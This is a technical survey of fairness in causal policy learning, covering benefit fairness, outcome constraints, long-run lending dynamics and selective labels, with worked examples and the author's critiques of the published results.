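Fairness in who receives an action can conflict with fairness in what results from it. Suppose the average outcome without treatment is 10 in both groups, and treatment adds 2 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. With groups of equal size, four policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Outcome, group 0 | Outcome, group 1 | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
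| Treat everyone | 12 | 11 | 1 | 11.5 |
| Treat half of group 0 and all of group 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Treat only group 0 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 11 |

A policy that treats everyone is fair in its actions but creates a new gap in outcomes between the groups. To avoid the gap, a policy must treat group 1 twice as often as group 0 or treat nobody.

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) defines action fairness as independence between the recommended action and the sensitive attribute, so that every group receives each action at the same rate. A weaker version requires this only among people who are alike in certain relevant covariates. The paper gives the example of an employment office that assigns citizens and foreigners to vocational training or language courses. Foreigners benefit more from the language courses, but an action-fair policy gives both groups similar shares of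 the places in each program. The paper describes action fairness as particularly relevant when a treatment's effect has the same sign in every group. Under that condition, a treatment that helps one group does not harm the other, but equal treatment can still produce unequal results, as it does in our example.

### Equal chances for equal benefit

Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, compare people by how much they stand to gain. The benefit of treating someone with attribute g, covariates x and mediators m is

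Δ(g, x, m) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | g, x, m]

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without treatment. Benefit fairness requires that people with the same benefit have the same chance of treatment in both groups. For every value δ,

P(A = 1 | Δ = δ, G = 0) = P(A = 1 | Δ = δ, G = 1)

A more ambitious standard, principal fairness, requires equal treatment rates across groups among the people whom the treatment would save. Plecko and Bareinboim object that nobody can identify these people. If 40% of patients survive without surgery and 60% survive with it, surgery may save 20% and kill nobody, or save 60% and kill 40%. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish the two cases.

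If the budget allows treatment for at most a share b of the population, their algorithm works like this:

1. Estimate the benefit for every kind of case.
2. If the people with a positive benefit make up no more than b, treat all of them.
3. Otherwise, find the cut-off at which the budget runs out and treat everyone above it.
4. Hold a lottery among those exactly at the cut-off, with the same odds in both groups.

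Their first theorem states that the algorithm's policy satisfies benefit fairness and that no policy within the budget achieves a better average outcome. Fairness does not lower the average outcome here because the algorithm treats those who gain most, and only the lottery leaves room for discrimination. Benefit fairness is therefore also a weak requirement. In our example, with a budget for half the population, the algorithm treats all of group 0 and none of group 1. This policy has the largest gap, but it is benefit-fair because nobody in group 1 gains as much as anyone in group 0.

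Kim and Zubizarreta (2023) give a less extreme example in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*. In their simulated sample of 100 people, treating everyone who would benefit meant treating fewer than 7% of one group. (We calculate 16% for the population they sampled.) They propose constraining the estimates of benefit, for example so that the average estimate is about the same in both groups.

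Plecko and Bareinboim's main example is cancer surgery. Severity M ranges from 0 to 1, and surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by M/3 for both sexes. Men are more severely ill on average. The share of patients with severity above m is 1 − m² among men and (1 − m)² among women. The hospital can operate on only half of all patients, so it operates when M exceeds 0.5. This policy is benefit-fair, but 75% of men and only 25% of women have surgery.

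Whether this gap is acceptable depends on its cause. Plecko and Bareinboim split it into direct, indirect and spurious effects of sex. In this example, the entire 50-percentage-point gap is an indirect effect through severity. Women attend regular screening, so doctors diagnose them earlier. The clinicians regard this path as unfair, so they use the stricter standard of causal benefit fairness. They recalculate each woman's benefit as if sex had not affected her severity, then apply the same algorithm to the adjusted benefits. As in quantile matching, they assume that each woman would have the same severity rank among men as she has among women. A woman with a severity of 0.5 is sicker than 75% of women. A man with that rank has a severity of √0.75, or 0.87, so her adjusted benefit is 0.29 instead of 0.17.

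The published cut-off of 1/4 for the adjusted benefit would leave part of the budget unused, since only 43.75% of patients exceed it. With a cut-off of about 0.236, the hospital uses the whole budget and operates on women with a severity above 0.29 and men with a severity above 0.71.

A second variant keeps the real benefits but uses a separate cut-off for each sex, so that the gap in treatment rates stays within a chosen limit. Plecko and Bareinboim use a limit of 20 points. They do not report what either correction costs in survival, so we calculated it from their model:

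| Rule | Men operated on | Women operated on | Lives saved per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit fairness | 75% | 25% | 125 |
| Gap of at most 20 points | 60% | 40% | 122 |
| Causal benefit fairness | 50% | 50% | 116 |

The causal rule saves 16 more women and 25 fewer men than the first rule. By the second theorem, it is optimal in a counterfactual world without the unfair effect, but that effect is still present for the hospital's actual patients. Calling this path unfair is also odd, because the women need less surgery as a result of screening that helped them.

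Plecko and Bareinboim also analysed the records of 50,827 intensive-care patients, 10.6% of whom received a ventilator. The share was 2.2 percentage points higher among men, and 1.6 points of this gap were a direct effect of sex. Allocating the same number of ventilators by estimated benefit reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and removing the direct effect of sex on the benefit reduced it to 0.7. The benefit is the estimated effect of ventilation on oxygen levels over the next three hours. The estimate adjusts for sex, age and three clinical measurements, so any other reason a physician had for ventilating a patient could distort it.

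Their algorithms cover one decision only, although *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* combines benefit fairness with long-run goals.

### Limiting disparity with the available actions

Benefit fairness does not limit the gap in outcomes. In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023) ask how far a decision-maker can control that gap with the actions available. Unlike Nabi and colleagues, they do not replace the real world with a fair one. They offer two constraints for a single decision and avoid the main flaw in the fair Q-learning guarantee by evaluating both under the new policy.

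The first, moderation breaking, is for gaps that the decision-maker considers illegitimate. It begins by splitting the expected outcome into three parts:

E[Y | a, g, x] = f(g, x) + k(a, g, x) + h(a, x)

The action cannot change f, and its effect h is the same in both groups. The constraint applies only to k, the part of the effect that depends on the group. It limits the squared difference between the two groups' average k under the new policy to at most a small ε. For example, a company that wants more job applications cannot change which industries people prefer, but it can choose recruiting methods that work equally well for every group.

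The data do not determine how to split the outcome into these parts. In our opening example, the total effect of treatment is 2 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, and all of the following splits fit equally well. With ε = 0, they lead to four different policies:

| Shared effect h | Group-specific effect k in groups 0 and 1 | Best policy allowed | Outcomes in groups 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | Treat only group 1 | 10 and 11 |
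| 2 | 0 and −1 | Treat only group 0 | 12 and 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | Treat nobody | 10 and 10 |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | Treat half of group 0 and all of group 1 | 11 and 11 |

The constraint therefore has no definite meaning until the analyst fixes the split. Gultchin and colleagues use a neural network with three components to determine it. They acknowledge that k could absorb the other two parts, report that they did not see this, and suggest regularisation as a safeguard. The problem seems to be more general, because in our table even splits in which k absorbs nothing can lead to opposite policies.

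They first fit the three-part network to the records, then train a second network to choose actions that maximise the predicted outcome, with a penalty that grows while the policy violates the constraint. If all variables are discrete, the second step becomes a linear program. To keep the policy close to the data, they restrict the actions to a range based on what similar cases received. In the experiments, however, this range could extend past the observed range by the observed range's full width on each side, so some predictions may be pure extrapolation.

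The second constraint, equal benefit, compares the new policy with the current one. The change in a person's outcome, Y_new − Y_old, must have the same distribution in both groups. This preserves existing gaps between the groups, which makes sense if the gaps are legitimate (as when a tax system favours working mothers) or if the aim is only to avoid widening them.

Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Gultchin and colleagues assume that the two are jointly normal for people with the same g and x, with a common variance V and an unknown correlation ρ. If μ is the average change, then

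P(Y_new − Y_old ≤ z | g, x) = Φ((z − μ)/√(2V(1 − ρ)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Letting ρ range from −1 to 1 gives an upper and a lower bound. With μ = 1 and V = 1, for instance, the share of people whom the new policy makes worse off could be anything from 0 to 31%. The method requires the upper bounds to match between the groups, and the lower bounds too. This is weaker than equal benefit: the bounds would match exactly even if the new policy harmed nobody in one group and 31% of the other. To estimate the new policy's average outcome, the method uses inverse probability weighting, as value search does.

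Gultchin and colleagues tested both constraints on data about New York City schools, with simulated funding levels and outcomes. The sensitive attribute was whether most of a school's students were white. Under a strict moderation-breaking constraint, the policy shifted funding away from majority-white schools. These schools also accounted for most of the loss in outcomes, though results were still better than under the old policy. Leaving G out of the policy made no difference. The equal-benefit constraint barely reduced outcomes overall. However, the estimated outcome for majority-white schools was suspiciously high, and they suggest that the weighting may have been unreliable because these schools made up only 7% of a small dataset.

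They also tested moderation breaking on a program that offered child care and home visits to premature infants with low birth weight. The action was the number of days in the program, the outcome was a cognitive test score at age three, and G was the mother's race. Here too, the strict constraint gave fewer days to the children of white mothers, and the average score was higher than under the old policy. Families chose how many days to attend, so the estimated effect of attendance may partly reflect differences between families.

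### Optimising reward and both kinds of fairness

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* treats action fairness, outcome fairness and reward as three separate objectives. Fair Q-learning also constrains actions and outcomes together, but only along forbidden paths. The double fairness method covers a single decision and lets the reward R differ from the outcome Y that matters for fairness. For example, an insurer may want to maximise revenue, while the fairness requirement concerns its customers' welfare.

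Let π(g, x) be the probability of treatment and Y^π(g, x) the expected outcome under the policy. The method measures unfairness by two averages over the covariates:

D₁ = E[(π(1, X) − π(0, X))²]

D₂ = E[(Y^π(1, X) − Y^π(0, X))²]

Both compare people who have the same covariates. The paper calls this "equal opportunity", though not in the usual sense. A counterfactual version compares a person with how they would be in the other group, using the additive method to estimate the covariates they would have had.

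A policy can make both measures zero only if neither group is ahead both with and without treatment. Let d₀ be group 1's lead over group 0 without treatment and d₁ its lead with treatment, among people with the same covariates. If the policy treats a share p of both groups, the gap is (1 − p)d₀ + p·d₁, which is zero at

p = d₀/(d₀ − d₁)

For instance, if group 1 is behind by 1 without treatment and ahead by 3 with it, a policy that treats a quarter of each group is both action-fair and outcome-fair. The paper states that such a policy is unique whenever it exists, but this is not true when d₀ and d₁ are both zero, because every action-fair policy is then also outcome-fair.

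In our opening example, d₀ = 0 and d₁ = −1, so p = 0 and the only doubly fair policy is to treat nobody. The method would select this policy even though treatment helps everyone, because it uses reward only to choose among the fairest policies. These form the Pareto set, which contains every policy whose D₁ or D₂ can be reduced only by increasing the other. If a unique doubly fair policy exists, it is the set's only member.

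To search this set, the algorithm tries a grid of weights α between 0 and 1. For each one it does the following:

1. Find the smallest possible value of max{αD₁, (1 − α)D₂}.
2. Among policies within a small slack κ of that value, find the smallest D₁ + D₂.
3. Among policies within κ of both values, choose the one with the highest estimated reward.

It then keeps the policy with the highest reward across all weights. Step 1 uses a maximum because a weighted sum can miss part of the Pareto set. The paper illustrates this with three policies whose (D₁, D₂) values it gives as (0, 0.7), (0.4, 0.66) and (1, 0.5). With these values, no weighted sum selects the second policy, but the maximum does at α = 0.6. However, the 0.5 appears to be a mistake. Using the paper's equations, we calculate an average outcome gap of 0.9 for the third policy, which makes it worse than the other two on both measures.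 The example therefore does not show the problem, although weighted sums do have this weakness in general.

The paper's theorems bound the regret relative to the best policy in the true Pareto set. With n records, correctly specified outcome models and a simple class of policies, regret shrinks at the rate √(log n/n). The counterfactual version adds a term of order √(d/n) for d covariates.

This rate depends on a separation condition, which requires a policy at distance δ from the Pareto set to be worse on the fairness criteria by at least a constant times δ. D₁ and D₂ are averages of squares, so the condition fails in our opening example if policies may randomise. A policy that treats a tenth of both groups is at distance 0.1 from the policy that treats nobody, but its D₂ is only 0.01. With 10,000 records and κ = √(log n/n) = 0.03, the algorithm would accept a policy that treats 17% of people.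 The distance from the fair policy then shrinks like √κ, or roughly n^(−1/4), which is much slower than the rate in the theorem.

The method was tested on two datasets. The first covers 18,276 customers of a Belgian motor insurer, whom the policy classifies as high or low risk. The second covers 335 North American students who applied to an entrepreneurship program, with later work at a startup as both reward and outcome. Gender was the sensitive attribute in both. The comparison included a method by Viviano and Bradic, which handles one kind of fairness at a time:

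| Policy | Insurance: reward | D₁ | D₂ | Training: reward | D₁ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Action fairness only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Outcome fairness only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Double fairness | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

For policies that do not randomise, D₁ is the share of people whose treatment would change if their recorded gender changed and nothing else did. In the training data, it falls from 68% to 9% with almost no loss of reward. Without a limit on places, the best policy would have admitted everyone, so the analysis capped admissions at 179, the number of students the program had actually accepted.

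However, the double fairness policy for the training data is not in the Pareto set, because the policy that considers only action fairness is better on both D₁ and D₂. The slack κ makes this possible. If κ followed the same formula as in the insurance analysis, it was about 0.26, larger than any of the differences involved. The high reward therefore comes from tolerating unfairness, and κ largely determines how much is tolerated.

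The insurance results have a more basic problem. The data contained no premiums, so the study generated them from the coverage plan, the claims and the customer's gender. The printed formula has no term for the risk classification, so reclassifying a customer would change neither the premium nor the claims. The estimated effects of the policy on revenue must therefore reflect existing differences between customers.

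### A guarantee for the worse-off group

*Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) provides a finite-sample guarantee on how the worse-off group will fare, which these three proposals lack. It again considers a single decision. The method first uses a neural network to recode the covariates so that a second network cannot predict G from them. A policy that uses only the recoded data is then approximately action-fair. Among such policies, one version of the method chooses the one that maximises the average outcome of whichever group does worse, a criterion called max-min fairness.

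Max-min fairness would treat everyone in our opening example and accept the gap of 1, because closing the gap does not help group 1. Frauen and colleagues prove that the criterion makes no difference if the policy may use G freely, because the policy can then achieve the best outcome for each group separately, which also maximises the overall average.

Their theorem shows that, with high probability, the worse-off group's true average outcome is at least the estimated average minus a margin, for all policies in the class at once, including the learned one. The margin shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of records, but grows quickly as one group gets smaller. Suppose outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the analyst uses outcome regressions, and the confidence level is 95%. With 24,646 records and two equal groups, we calculate a margin of at least 0.27. If one group makes up only 10% of the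 population, the margin exceeds the whole range of outcomes. The proof also treats the outcome regressions as exact, so the margin doesn't account for errors in them.

In a simulated lending problem with 3,000 cases, the average outcomes were:

| Policy | Overall | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Action fairness | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| Action fairness and max-min | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

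Action fairness alone removed nearly all of the gain for the worse-off group (group 0) and left group 1 almost unaffected. Adding the max-min objective restored group 0 to about its unrestricted level but halved group 1's outcome. These figures are uncertain evidence about the size of the effects because they cannot come from the equation printed in the paper, which limits each group's average to at most 1.

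Frauen and colleagues also applied the method to data from Oregon, where a 2008 lottery offered free health insurance to low-income adults. The outcome was out-of-pocket medical spending, scored so that higher values are better. Men, the worse-off group, averaged 0.101 under the unrestricted policy, 0.093 with action fairness and 0.100 when the max-min objective was added. The 0.100 figure varied by about 0.011 between runs, so the results do not show that the objective helped men. The analysis treated the decision to sign up, rather than the lottery draw, as the action, and so lost the benefit of randomisation.

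## Long-run differences between groups

A bank may lend to the same people many times, and each loan changes the credit score used for the next decision. A policy can therefore treat both groups alike in every round and still increase the difference between their credit scores.

Suppose everyone in group 0 starts with a score of 6 and everyone in group 1 with a score of 4. A borrower with score x repays with probability x/10. Repayment raises the score by 1, default lowers it by 1, and without a loan it stays the same. A loan therefore changes the score by 0.2x − 1 on average, which is +0.2 in group 0 and −0.2 in group 1. If the bank lends to everyone, the average scores after one round are 6.2 and 3.8. In the second round, the average rises by 0.24 to 6.44 in group 0 and falls by 0.24 to 3.56 in group 1.

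| Policy | Gap at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 2 | 2.4 | 2.88 |
| Lend at a score of 5 or more | 2 | 2.2 | 2.44 |
| Lend to nobody | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Lending to everyone satisfies demographic parity and is counterfactually fair at every step, because the decision does not depend on the person. Yet it widens the gap more than a rule that gives group 1 no loans, because defaults damage the borrowers' scores. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, credit Liu and colleagues with showing in 2018 that repeatedly enforcing demographic parity or equal opportunity can increase disparities, sometimes more than plain profit maximisation does.

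The gap can also narrow. Jabbari and Wang study a bank that lends to people whose scores a loan should raise, even at a short-term loss. In both groups, most of these people eventually reach the top of the scale, which narrows the gap. They prove that fairness can cost the bank nearly all its profit in a single round, even when the groups are almost identical, but that it costs little in the long run. The long-run result holds only if these borrowers hardly ever default or the bank makes many loans to each person before their score changes. The bank's policy would not help group 1 in our example, because a loan lowers the expected score there.

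### Earlier approaches

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras et al., 2019) proposes causal graphs as a common language for such feedback. A new policy replaces only one equation of a structural causal model, so an analyst can simulate its effects over many rounds or add another decision-maker. In one simulation, a credit bureau raises every score below 600 to 600. This helps members of the disadvantaged group get loans, but if the bank's threshold is below 600, their average outcome worsens because many cannot repay.

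*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) shows how to compute an optimal policy under a long-run fairness constraint. The constraint requires the average benefit to individuals, such as how often they receive loans, to be the same in both groups over time, with later rounds counting for less. Let λ(g, x, a) be the discounted share of time that people in group g spend in state x and receive action a. The bank's reward and the constraint are both linear in λ, although the constraint is not linear in the policy, so a linear program can find the best λ. The policy then chooses action a with probability λ(g, x, a)/Σ_{a′} λ(g, x, a′). The solution is exact if the dynamics are known, there are finitely many states and G never changes. Some problems have no fair policy, and in others every fair policy is randomised.

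For larger problems, they sample many candidate policies, keep the best of those that meet the constraint, and sample again near those. In a loan simulation, this reduced the gap in lending from 0.42 to the permitted 0.10, while the bank's reward fell only from 10.43 to 10.40. A policy designed to be fair to the initial population, ignoring later changes, had a gap of 0.14.

Wen and colleagues also describe a path-specific variant, which changes only the starting point. It gives members of the majority the income they would have had in the minority, then compares long-run outcomes. Under this variant, the bank is responsible for any gap that its own treatment of the groups creates, but not for an income gap that existed at the start.

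If the dynamics are unknown, the method first explores with a policy that is fair under any dynamics. Regret over N episodes then grows like N^(2/3), as it does for explore-then-exploit algorithms in bandits. The paper's proof sets the fairness tolerance to N^(−2/3), which would require more than N episodes of exploration. The N^(2/3) rate follows if the tolerance is N^(−1/3).

Hu and Zhang measure both the long-term effect of G through earlier decisions and the short-term effect, which is G's direct influence on each decision. In their loan simulation, the short-term effect stayed at or below 0.02 in all five rounds under a model constrained to equal opportunity, while the long-term effect grew from 0.080 to 0.352.

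Some of this growth in the gap would have occurred under any lending policy, because in every round the simulation raises one group's financial status by 0.8 more than the other's, whatever the bank decides.

### Qualification gain parity

*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, by Jacob Lear and Lu Zhang, offers a way to separate a policy's contribution to the gap from changes that would have happened anyway. Let q_g(x, x′) be the qualification that a member of group g gains by moving from state x to state x′. Gains must add up, so that moving from x to x″ by way of x′ gives the same total as moving there directly. Over T rounds, the value function of a policy π is

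V_g^π(x) = E[Σ_{t=1}^{T} q_g(X_t, X_{t+1}) | X_1 = x]

This is the expected total gain of a person who starts in state x, under two interventions: one puts π into use and the other sets the sensitive attribute to g. A policy has qualification gain parity if

C(π) = E[V_0^π(X_1)] − E[V_1^π(X_1)] = 0

where each average covers the starting states of that group. If q is simply the change in score, lending to everyone in our example gives C = 0.44 − (−0.44) = 0.88, which is how much the gap widened.

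The criterion compares gains rather than levels, so lending to nobody satisfies it but leaves the gap at 2. Total gains depend only on the first and last states, so one group could fall behind for years provided that it caught up by round T. C also measures the total effect of G on gains, so an analyst cannot declare some of the causal paths permissible.

To account for initial differences, Lear and Zhang add an imaginary earlier round in which both groups have the same distribution. They then use a causal model to estimate what each person's qualification would have been in either group. We find this model unnecessary when both groups have the same gain function. An additive gain is the final level minus the initial level, so the extra term is the difference between the groups' average starting levels. In our example this difference is 2, which raises C to 2.88, the final gap. This calculation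 assumes, as they do, that nothing confounds G and the starting qualifications.

### Direct, indirect and spurious policy effects

To find the sources of the gap, they compare π with two hypothetical policies. The baseline policy never lends. The virtual policy moves people between states as π does, but counts each round's gain as if nobody had received a loan in that round. The value function then splits into three parts:

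V_g^π = (V_g^π − V_g^virtual) + (V_g^virtual − V_g^baseline) + V_g^baseline

The direct, indirect and spurious policy effects are the differences between the groups in these parts, and they add up to C. "Spurious" here means the part that the policy does not cause, not confounding. The printed definitions of the direct and indirect effects each have the wrong group in one place. Taken literally, they would make the direct effect equal to all of C.

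Suppose that in our example everyone's score also grows by a tenth in each round, with or without a loan. If the bank lends to everyone, the gains over two rounds are:

| Source of the gain | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, in the round in which people receive them (direct) | 0.56 | −0.36 | 0.92 |
| Changes in later growth because of earlier loans (indirect) | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
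| Growth without any loans (spurious) | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Total | 1.84 | 0.46 | 1.38 |

Part of the direct effect is delayed, because the first loan changes people's chance of repaying the second and therefore how much they benefit from it. After the first loan, the second adds 0.36 in group 0 and subtracts 0.16 in group 1, compared with 0.32 and 0.12 without the first loan. This delayed effect makes up 0.08 of the direct effect, twice as much as the whole indirect effect.

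The direct effect is related to benefit fairness, the requirement that people with the same benefit have the same chance of treatment. The benefit Δ(x, g) is now the expected gain with a loan minus the expected gain without one. Lear and Zhang prove that

direct policy effect = Σ_x n_0(x) π(x, 0) Δ(x, 0) − Σ_x n_1(x) π(x, 1) Δ(x, 1)

where n_g(x) is the expected number of rounds that a member of group g spends in state x, and π(x, g) is the probability of a loan. Under a benefit-fair policy, this probability depends only on the benefit. If the two groups also encounter each level of benefit equally often, the two sums are equal and the direct effect is zero. Otherwise it can be large. Lending to everyone is benefit-fair, but in our example the direct effect is 0.92 because group 0 is mostly in states where loans help and group 1 in states where they harm.

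### The algorithm and its results

The learning algorithm extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that adjusts a neural network in small steps to make successful actions more likely. It repeats the following:

1. Run the current policy and record states, decisions, rewards and qualification gains.
2. Estimate the value of each decision for the bank's reward and, separately for each group, for future qualification gains.
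3. Estimate the gap Ĉ by averaging the values for qualification gains in each group, reweighted for the change in policy, and subtracting one average from the other.
4. Change the network to increase the bank's estimated reward, minus a penalty for moving far from the old policy and a penalty proportional to Ĉ².

A variant, PPO-Cb, adds a penalty for violating benefit fairness. It compares each member of one group with each member of the other and penalises differences in their chance of a loan. The penalty has full weight if the two members' benefits are equal and half weight if they differ by a chosen amount ε.

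No theorem guarantees that the learned policy has qualification gain parity. The theoretical results are identities, and a penalty lets the algorithm accept some unfairness in exchange for more reward. The printed penalty also differs from C², because Ĉ averages the gain remaining at each round instead of measuring the gain from the start. Suppose group 0 gains 1 in the first of two rounds and nothing in the second, while group 1 gains nothing and then 1. Their total gains are equal, but the average remaining gain is 0.5 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, so the algorithm would penalise a policy that satisfies the criterion.

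For small problems with known dynamics, a finite-horizon version of Wen and colleagues' linear program would solve the constrained problem exactly if the analyst used the expected qualification gain as the benefit to individuals.

Lear and Zhang tested the algorithm in a simulated lending market. Repayment raises a score by 1, default lowers it by 1, and the score also drifts randomly by −1, 0 or 1 regardless of the lending decision. One setting takes its repayment probabilities from Home Credit data, and another from Lending Club data. In both, the disadvantaged group starts with lower scores. In a third setting, the groups start equal but the drift favours one of them.

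The gain function is proportional to the change in the cube of the score, so moving from 6 to 7 counts about twice as much as moving from 4 to 5. If group 0 rises from 6 to 7, group 1 has to rise from 4 to about 5.8 for parity, which narrows the gap in scores from 2 to about 1.2. What parity requires therefore depends largely on the choice of gain function.

The baselines were ordinary PPO, A-PPO (which penalises violations of equal opportunity) and F-PPO-L (which penalises differences between the groups' feature distributions). The paper reports its results only as graphs. Both new variants had smaller gaps in qualification gain than all three baselines in every setting, as expected, since only they optimise this measure. The basic variant's profit was fairly competitive, but adding the benefit-fairness penalty tended to reduce profit. With the adjustment for initial differences, both variants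 also brought the groups' final score distributions closer together than the baselines did.

During training, the direct effect changed much more than the indirect one. Lear and Zhang conclude that optimisation is better at reducing the direct effect, but the simulation may partly explain the difference. The drift does not depend on the score, so if the gain were just the change in score, the indirect effect would be zero under any policy, except for people at the ends of the scale.

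### When the bank sees only some repayments

A bank can see whether someone repays only if it lends to them. This selective-labels problem affects both a policy's estimated reward and its measured fairness. Creager and colleagues treat the unseen repayments as missing data. Their estimator uses regression to predict the result of each loan, then corrects the predictions with weighted records of loans made under the old policy. In a one-round simulation, it was more accurate than regression alone, which did worst for policies with low thresholds because the old policy had rarely lent to people with low scores. The method needs some randomness in the old policy's decisions.

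*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the problem to many rounds. It first shows that measuring fairness only among borrowers can hide unfairness. Suppose each group has 100 applicants who would repay, and the bank accepts 90 of them in group 0 and 30 in group 1. The gap in equal opportunity is 60 percentage points. But all borrowers were accepted, so the acceptance rate among borrowers who repay is 100% in both groups, and the measured gap is always zero.

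Their remedy is to predict repayment for rejected applicants. Let r_g be the share of group g that the bank rejects and ε_g the average amount by which the predictor overestimates repayment among them. For the gap between the shares of each group able to repay,

measured gap = true gap + r_1ε_1 − r_0ε_0

Equal prediction errors do not cancel if the rejection rates differ. If the bank rejects 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and the predictor underestimates repayment by 0.1 for both groups, the measured gap is off by 0.06.

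The true gap is at most ω if the measured gap and the total prediction bias are each at most ω/2. The bank cannot observe the bias directly, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from earlier borrowers, weighted to resemble the people the bank now rejects. This requires overlap, meaning that anyone the bank might reject now must have had some chance of a loan under an earlier policy. Adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper limit on ε_g, which their main theorem uses to guarantee fairness with high probability.

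The proof has a gap, because an upper limit on a signed error does not limit its size. If the predictor underestimates repayment by 0.3 and the margin is also 0.3, the upper limit is zero, so the bias counts as zero in the theorem's condition. A lower limit on the error would close this gap. The margin is also larger than printed, because according to the theorem it comes from, it should shrink like N^(−3/8) for N borrowers, not N^(−1/2). For ω = 0.05 and half of each group rejected, we calculate that the guarantee needs about 4 million borrowers per group, even with the simplest predictor and no estimated bias.

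Their algorithm, SELLF, trains the predictor and the policy together. It penalises measured gaps above ω/2 and also penalises large weights, which encourages the policy to give loans to more kinds of applicants. The tests used simulated environments based on real data, with ω = 0.05. The lending test measured equal opportunity, the bail test measured whether decisions were equally accurate in both groups, and the school test measured the gap in exam success. POCAR is a long-term fairness method that normally sees only the accepted people's results. Every algorithm started with a capital of 1,000, which the rewards include:

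| Algorithm | Lending: gap | Reward | Bail: gap | Reward | School: gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 999 | 0.15 | 1,220 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 839 | 0.14 | 1,203 |
| POCAR with all results visible | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 920 | 0.12 | 1,069 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 991 | 0.12 | 1,132 |
| SELLF without full overlap | 0.05 | 1,326 | 0.02 | 956 | 0.14 | 1,158 |

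SELLF was at least as fair as the method that had access to every result, and it earned more. The borrowers-only measure was misleading in lending. It showed no gap for POCAR to correct, so POCAR was almost as unfair as PPO. However, fairness reduced profit in lending, where SELLF made 246 compared with 625 for PPO. In the school test, no algorithm met the limit, because students' backgrounds influence exam success more than admissions do.

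These fairness measures are statistical and do not separate the causal paths by which G affects the results. SELLF achieves equal opportunity in lending partly by accepting riskier applicants, some of whom default and lose a point of their credit score. Equal opportunity does not measure this harm because it covers only people who would repay.

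## When causal fairness constraints leave everyone worse off

A fairness constraint can hurt the people it is meant to help, as with SELLF's riskier loans. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that such harm is typical of causal constraints. They prove that for nearly every population, if a policy satisfies one of several causal definitions of fairness, there is another policy that all stakeholders in a broad class prefer. "Everyone" in this section's title means these stakeholders, who judge the policy by certain goals and may not include the people it decides about.

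### Two families of definitions

Their example is a college with a limited number of places. A = 1 means admission, G is the applicant's race, and Y(1) is 1 if the applicant would graduate after being admitted. One family of definitions compares the college's decisions with what would have happened to the applicants:

- Counterfactual equalized odds: among applicants who would graduate if admitted, both groups have the same admission rate, and likewise among those who would not.
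- Conditional principal fairness: the admission rate is the same in both groups among applicants with the same Y(0), the same Y(1) and the same value of W, a coarse summary of their covariates.
- Counterfactual predictive parity: among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated is the same in both groups.

The second definition is a conditional version of principal fairness, which Imai and Jiang introduced in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2022).

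The other family limits the effect of race on the decision. It contains counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. For a set of paths Π, the latter requires

E[A with G changed along Π | W] = E[A | W]

for every value of W. If Π contains all paths from G to A and W contains everything the college observes, this is counterfactual fairness.

### What it means for a policy to be dominated

Suppose each member of the admissions committee values admitting an applicant with features x at

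u(x) = E[Y(1) | x] + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to group 1, otherwise 0)

where group 1 is underrepresented. Members differ only in λ ≥ 0, the weight they give to diversity. One policy Pareto dominates another if no member likes it less and at least one likes it more. It strongly dominates the other if every member likes it more.

We constructed an example with 3,000 applicants and 1,500 places. The last column shows how likely each applicant would have been to get a high score if they had belonged to the other group.

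| Type | Applicants | Chance of graduating if admitted | Chance of a high score in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, high score | 900 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Group 0, low score | 600 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Group 1, high score | 600 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Group 1, low score | 900 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The college has to choose four admission probabilities. Write a and b for high and low scorers in group 0, and c and d for those in group 1. Counterfactual fairness requires

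a = 0.5c + 0.5d

b = 0.25c + 0.75d

c = 0.75a + 0.25b

d = 0.5a + 0.5b

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a − b = 0.25(c − d), and the other two give c − d = 0.25(a − b). Both differences must therefore be zero, and all four probabilities are equal, so the only fair way to fill the places is to draw lots.

| Policy | Group 0, high | Group 0, low | Group 1, high | Group 1, low | Admitted from group 1 | Graduates |
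|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 450 | 300 | 300 | 450 | 750 | 900 |
| A policy that dominates it | 720 | 0 | 600 | 180 | 780 | 1,128 |
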